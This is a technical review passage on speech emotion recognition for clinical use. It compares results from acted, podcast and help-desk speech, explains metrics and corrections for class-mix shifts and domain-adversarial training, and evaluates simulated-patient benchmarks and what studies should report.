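*The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (Reddy Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used these podcasts and attracted 93 teams. The test set had 400 turns for each of eight emotions, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The winning system, described in *MEDUSA* (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025), was right 43.2% of the time, with an average F1 of 0.43. It combined 14 models, most of which used both the sound and an automatic transcript. *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized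 Emotion Prediction* reports that a single system with an F1 just above 0.4 beat more than 95% of the entries.

The winners trained on all the annotators' votes instead of the majority label. If two annotators voted for happy and one for neutral, they trained the model to predict two thirds happy and one third neutral. When the team trained four of its models on single labels, the models' average F1 fell from 0.421 to 0.389. This method should suit clinics, where annotators often disagree, and it also lets developers use recordings that have no majority label.

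A second contest asked for ratings of valence, arousal and dominance. It used the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which falls if a system's numbers are too high, too low or too close together:

CCC = 2 × covariance / (variance of the system's numbers + variance of the reference numbers + squared difference between their averages)

For the system that outputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 when patients rate their pain 2, 4, 6 and 8, the CCC is only 2 × 2.5 / (1.25 + 5 + 6.25) = 0.4.

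Lertpetchpun, Feng and colleagues (2025) won this contest with the entry described in *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge*. Its average CCC was 0.608, and the organisers' baseline scored 0.580. One of the team's systems scored 0.659 on the development recordings but 0.568 on the test set. Both sets came from the same podcast collection, so a score can drop this much even without a move from healthy speakers to patients.

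### From actors and podcasts to real conversations

*Performance Gaps in Acted and Naturalistic Speech* (Kawaoto, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared training on IEMOCAP's acted speech with training on podcast speech, using sets of the same size with the same mix of four emotions. A pretrained speech model fine-tuned on the acted set scored 74.5% on acted speech but 38.1% on podcasts, where guessing gives 25%. When fine-tuned on podcasts instead, the model scored 47.4% on podcasts.

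Training on podcasts therefore recovered only nine of the 36 points lost, whereas training on calls had recovered 15 of the 19 lost on the French emergency calls. The podcasts seem to be hard for this model whichever collection it is trained on. Kawaoto and colleagues suggest that acted speech is easier because actors exaggerate their emotions. Less certain labels could also lower the scores on the podcasts.

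The team then tested its models on six calls to an IT help desk, which contained 283 neutral utterances, eight happy ones and seven angry ones. Models trained only on actors' speech labelled between 222 and 269 of the neutral utterances as happy. Models fine-tuned on the full podcast set scored best, but mostly by labelling utterances as neutral. The counts for one of them are consistent with labelling all 298 utterances as neutral, which would be right 95% of the time but miss all seven angry ones, and anger was the emotion the team most wanted to detect.

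Kawaoto and colleagues also tried continued pretraining, in which a model processes more unlabelled speech before it learns any emotion labels. This might appeal to a clinic because it could use its own recordings without paying anyone to label them. In tests on podcasts with both sound and text, one version of the method changed the score by between −7.5 and +11.1 points. The largest gain came from extra pretraining on actors, so adapting to podcasts can't explain it. The team didn't try pretraining on unlabelled recordings from the new setting and then fine-tuning on labelled actors, which is the combination that would help a clinic most.

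In the Italian study *Are we all good actors?*, Grossi, Milella and colleagues trained a classifier on acted speech and tested it on natural conversation in the same language. Volunteers had recorded short sentences on their own equipment while acting out seven emotions, and the researchers kept only the 2,253 clips in which most listeners recognised the intended emotion. The average F1 was 39% on new speakers from the same collection and 26% on 57 recordings of people, mostly over 65, talking about memories after hearing songs they had chosen.

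The classifier's average F1 of 26% is no better than that of a program that always answers "joy". The conversations contained only joy, neutral speech and sadness, and 36 of the 57 recordings were joyful. Such a program would have an F1 of 2 × 36 / (36 + 57) = 0.77 for joy and 0 for the other two, which averages 26%. The classifier recognised only two of the 36 joyful recordings and labelled most of the others neutral.

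Grossi and colleagues suspect that age is partly responsible, since older voices can be quieter and less steady. The classifier did even worse on film and television clips dubbed by older actors, with an average F1 of 18%, and it missed all 34 angry clips. Training on one kind of acting therefore doesn't guarantee success with another, and the drop on natural conversation can't all be due to the speakers' sincerity.

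Podcasts and service calls have the advantage of unacted speech, but the speakers are still not patients. Podcasters know they have an audience and choose what to publish, and the MSP-Podcast team kept only clean audio. Help-desk customers may be annoyed, but they are usually not in pain, short of breath or waiting for bad news. Neither source includes many voices changed by disease. The Odyssey model was trained on podcasts, and it labelled most neutral sentences by people with Parkinson's disease, ALS or cerebral palsy as sad.

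### Correcting for a new mix of emotions

The help-desk results show what happens when a model expects the wrong mix of emotions. Only 19% of the acted training examples were neutral, compared with 95% of the utterances in the calls. If a model outputs a probability for each emotion, developers can correct for this without retraining it. They multiply each probability by the emotion's new share of the data divided by its old share, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

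corrected probability = (probability × new share / old share) / (sum of the same product over all emotions)

Suppose a frustration detector was trained on data in which half the turns showed frustration, and it gives a new turn a 0.80 probability of frustration. If 10% of turns in the service show frustration, the correction multiplies each class's probability by its rate in the service divided by its rate in the training data. This gives 0.80 × 0.10/0.50 = 0.16 for frustrated and 0.20 × 0.90/0.50 = 0.36 for not frustrated. The corrected probability of frustration is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36), or about 0.31.

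With two classes, the correction never changes the order in which a model ranks the turns, so it can't help the model distinguish frustrated people from calm ones. It does make the probabilities more accurate and prevent many false alarms. On the help-desk calls, it would turn most of the false "happy" labels into "neutral". It would also make the model less likely to answer "angry", because anger made up 20% of the training examples but only 2% of the calls.

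A clinic often doesn't know the new share. It can label a random sample of its own recordings, or estimate the share from how often the detector raises an alarm:

estimated share = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

With 80% recall and 80% specificity, a detector that flags 26% of turns implies that (0.26 − 0.20) / 0.60, or 10%, are frustrated.

Both formulas assume that each class still looks or sounds the same. Frustrated patients must sound like the frustrated people in the training data, and calm patients like the calm ones, so that only their numbers have changed. Illness can break this assumption. If a disease makes calm patients sound tense, the detector will flag more of them, and the second formula will treat the extra false alarms as extra frustration. In this invented example, the disease lowers specificity from 80% to 60%:

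| | Only the mix changes | Calm patients also sound tense |
|---|---|---|
| Turns that are frustrated | 10% | 10% |
| Turns flagged | 26% | 44% |
| Estimated share of frustrated turns | 10% | 40% |
| Alarms expected to be right | 31% | 73% |
| Alarms that are right | 31% | 18% |

In the second case, the correction makes staff far too confident in the alarms. Labelling a random sample of turns would give the clinic the right share of frustrated turns. It would then expect 31% of alarms to be right instead of 73%, but that is still too high. To find the remaining error, the clinic would also have to check some of the alarms.

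Developers can also change the mix of emotions in the training data. Lertpetchpun and colleagues kept the same number of turns for each emotion, which meant discarding more than 28,000 of the 29,243 neutral ones. On the development recordings, the average CCC rose from 0.600 to 0.659. Nearly all of the gain was in valence, which rose from 0.557 to 0.733. Equal numbers suited this contest because its test set was also balanced. A clinic where most people sound neutral would need a different mix or have to correct the predicted probabilities afterwards.

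### Hiding the dataset from the model

Domain-adversarial training tackles differences in the recordings themselves, such as telephone noise. The network has an encoder, which turns each recording into a list of numbers, and two classifiers that use those numbers. One predicts the emotion and the other predicts which dataset the recording came from. The dataset classifier learns to be right, while the encoder learns to make it wrong:

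encoder's penalty = emotion error − λ × dataset error

The number λ sets how much weight training gives to hiding which dataset a recording came from, relative to recognising the emotion. If the encoder passes on the hiss of a telephone line, the dataset classifier can use it to identify the patient calls, so the classifier's error falls and the encoder's penalty rises. Over many examples, the encoder learns to leave out the hiss. The patient recordings don't need emotion labels, because the dataset classifier only needs to be told which dataset each recording came from, and developers always know that.

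This method can do harm when the mix of emotions differs between actors and patients. Suppose it works perfectly, so that the encoder's numbers follow the same distribution for both groups. An emotion classifier that uses only these numbers must then flag the same share of turns in each group. If half of the actors' turns are frustrated and the classifier labels every actor turn correctly, it will also flag half of the patients' turns. If only 10% of the patients' turns are frustrated, at least 40 of every 100 will be false alarms. To avoid this, developers would first have to select acted turns so that the two sets had a similar mix of emotions.

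The method can also remove signs of illness. Depressed people often speak slowly. If all the depressed speakers are in the patient dataset, slow speech indicates which dataset a recording came from, so the encoder learns to discard it. The method can't distinguish medically useful differences, such as slow speech, from irrelevant ones, such as telephone hiss.

An encoder trained to hide which of two clinics a recording came from would be less likely to discard signs of depression than one trained to hide whether the speaker was an actor or a patient, provided that the clinics' patients were similarly ill. Hospitals in Aachen and Oldenburg, for example, both recorded depressed patients and healthy people answering the same questions. Aachen's patients had more severe symptoms, so developers would need to match the two patient groups by severity first.

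Lertpetchpun and colleagues tried the reverse of adversarial training on podcasts, training a network to identify the speaker as well as the emotion. Adding speaker identification lowered the average CCC from 0.659 to 0.642, while adding gender identification barely changed it (0.661). Information about individual speakers can therefore interfere with emotion recognition, which is the kind of problem adversarial training is meant to solve, but the result doesn't show that penalising such information would help. The team thinks the network learned too much about a few voices, because about a quarter of the speakers supplied 80% of the data.

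### Simulated patients

Privacy makes it hard to share recordings of therapy, so some researchers use recordings of people playing patients. For *CBT-Audio*, Hu, Ye and colleagues (2026) took 1,802 patient turns from 96 teaching videos about cognitive behavioural therapy, in which actors, trainees or clinicians played the patients. Ten freely available models rated the patient's distress from 1 to 5, using the recording, the transcript or both.

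Google's small Gemma-4-E4B model did best, with an average error of 0.72 points when it had both the recording and the transcript, and 0.75 with the transcript alone. Adding the recording reduced the average error of eight of the ten models, four of them significantly. The largest improvement was 0.15 points.

The recording helped most when the voice and the words disagreed. In one exercise, a patient rated the anxiety of an imagined situation as "nine" but said it calmly and laughed. Models given only the transcript greatly overestimated the distress. The recording could also mislead models. When another patient said "I feel proud" in an excited voice, models given the recording rated the patient as more distressed than models given only the transcript did.

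However, the labels came from another AI model, OpenAI's GPT-audio 1.5. It described each patient's emotional state, and software matched the description to one of the five levels. Five experts rated 194 of the clips, and their consensus was within one point of the label 81% of the time. Gemma was within one point 90% of the time across the full set. These figures cover different clips, but Gemma may agree with the labels more often than the experts did partly because it imitates GPT-audio.

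The labelling method may also exaggerate the benefit of recordings. The team asked GPT-audio to use tone, pace and voice quality as evidence, so a model that also uses the voice should match the labels more easily. The ten models ranked in a similar order on the experts' ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.88, so the comparison between models is more reliable than the size of their errors.

Language models can also play the patient in text, mainly so that trainee therapists can practise. Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *PSI-Bench*, tested seven models, each with two ways of instructing it to play someone with depression:

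| | Human conversations | Simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 18 | 64 to 319 |
| Talking mainly about the problem | over 40% throughout the first 16 turns | most moved on by about turn 3 |
| Neutral messages | roughly 30% to 50% at any turn | hardly any after the first turn |

The simulated patients also became positive too soon. Their share of positive messages was rising rapidly by the fourth turn, while the people's emotions changed less and more slowly. Twenty mental-health professionals read pairs of simulated conversations, and the majority usually agreed with the benchmark about which was more realistic. But the researchers had chosen pairs at least four places apart in the ranking, so this doesn't show that the benchmark can separate similar simulators.

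Even the benchmark's human conversations were acted or written by paid volunteers, not taken from therapy. The benchmark therefore measures how closely a simulation resembles another imitation, and real patients may differ from both.

Simulated text of this kind would be poor training data for an emotion detector. The detector would learn from long messages that name the emotion and from few of the neutral remarks that cause most false alarms. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may write shorter, less tidy replies. Researchers could check this by running the same tests on newer models, preferably with real therapy sessions for comparison.

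### What researchers test and what they should report

Researchers often cite medicine as a reason to study emotion recognition but do not test on patients. *Unrequited Emotions* (Wong, Talat and colleagues, 2026) examined a random sample of 88 papers on speech emotion recognition. Sixteen named healthcare, almost always mental health, as a motivation. Of these, 11 tested almost entirely on acted speech, three used only recordings the researchers had collected themselves, and two used a collection of speech under real and simulated stress.

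The sample came mainly from speech-technology conferences and left out medical journals, so it probably underestimates how much clinical testing exists. Wong and colleagues suggest that researchers match their data to their purpose by changing one or the other. IEMOCAP, for instance, would be a good basis for studying how actors portray emotion on television. A team with only acted recordings could also stop citing healthcare as a reason for its work.

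A team that tests on patients should run one fixed model on both acted and patient recordings, with the threshold chosen beforehand. It should also ask people to judge both sets, so that readers can compare the model's drop in score with the human judges' drop.

For each emotion, researchers should report the number of true cases, how many of them the classifier found and how many false alarms it gave, next to the results of a program that always gives the most common answer. Grossi and colleagues' table of errors lets readers work out that the classifier did no better on average F1 than always giving the same answer, which they couldn't do from an overall score alone.

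The team should count false alarms separately on recordings that nobody selected for their emotion, such as every call in a given week. It should report how many recordings it left out and why, because a live system will also have to process short, noisy and slurred speech. It should also report who labeled the recordings and how often the labelers agreed. Where patients can answer, the team should ask them how they felt and score the system against those answers separately.

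Finally, the test needs enough true cases. If a model finds about 80% of them, the team needs roughly 62 to measure that recall to within ten points either way. If 10% of turns are frustrated, that means labelling about 620 turns. The number rises when several cases come from the same patient, because they tend to be alike:

cases needed = 62 × (1 + (cases per patient − 1) × correlation between cases from the same patient)

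With five frustrated turns per patient and a correlation of 0.3, the team would need about 136 frustrated turns, from 27 or 28 frustrated patients. The help-desk test had seven angry utterances, so a model that missed all seven could still have a true recall for anger as high as 41%.
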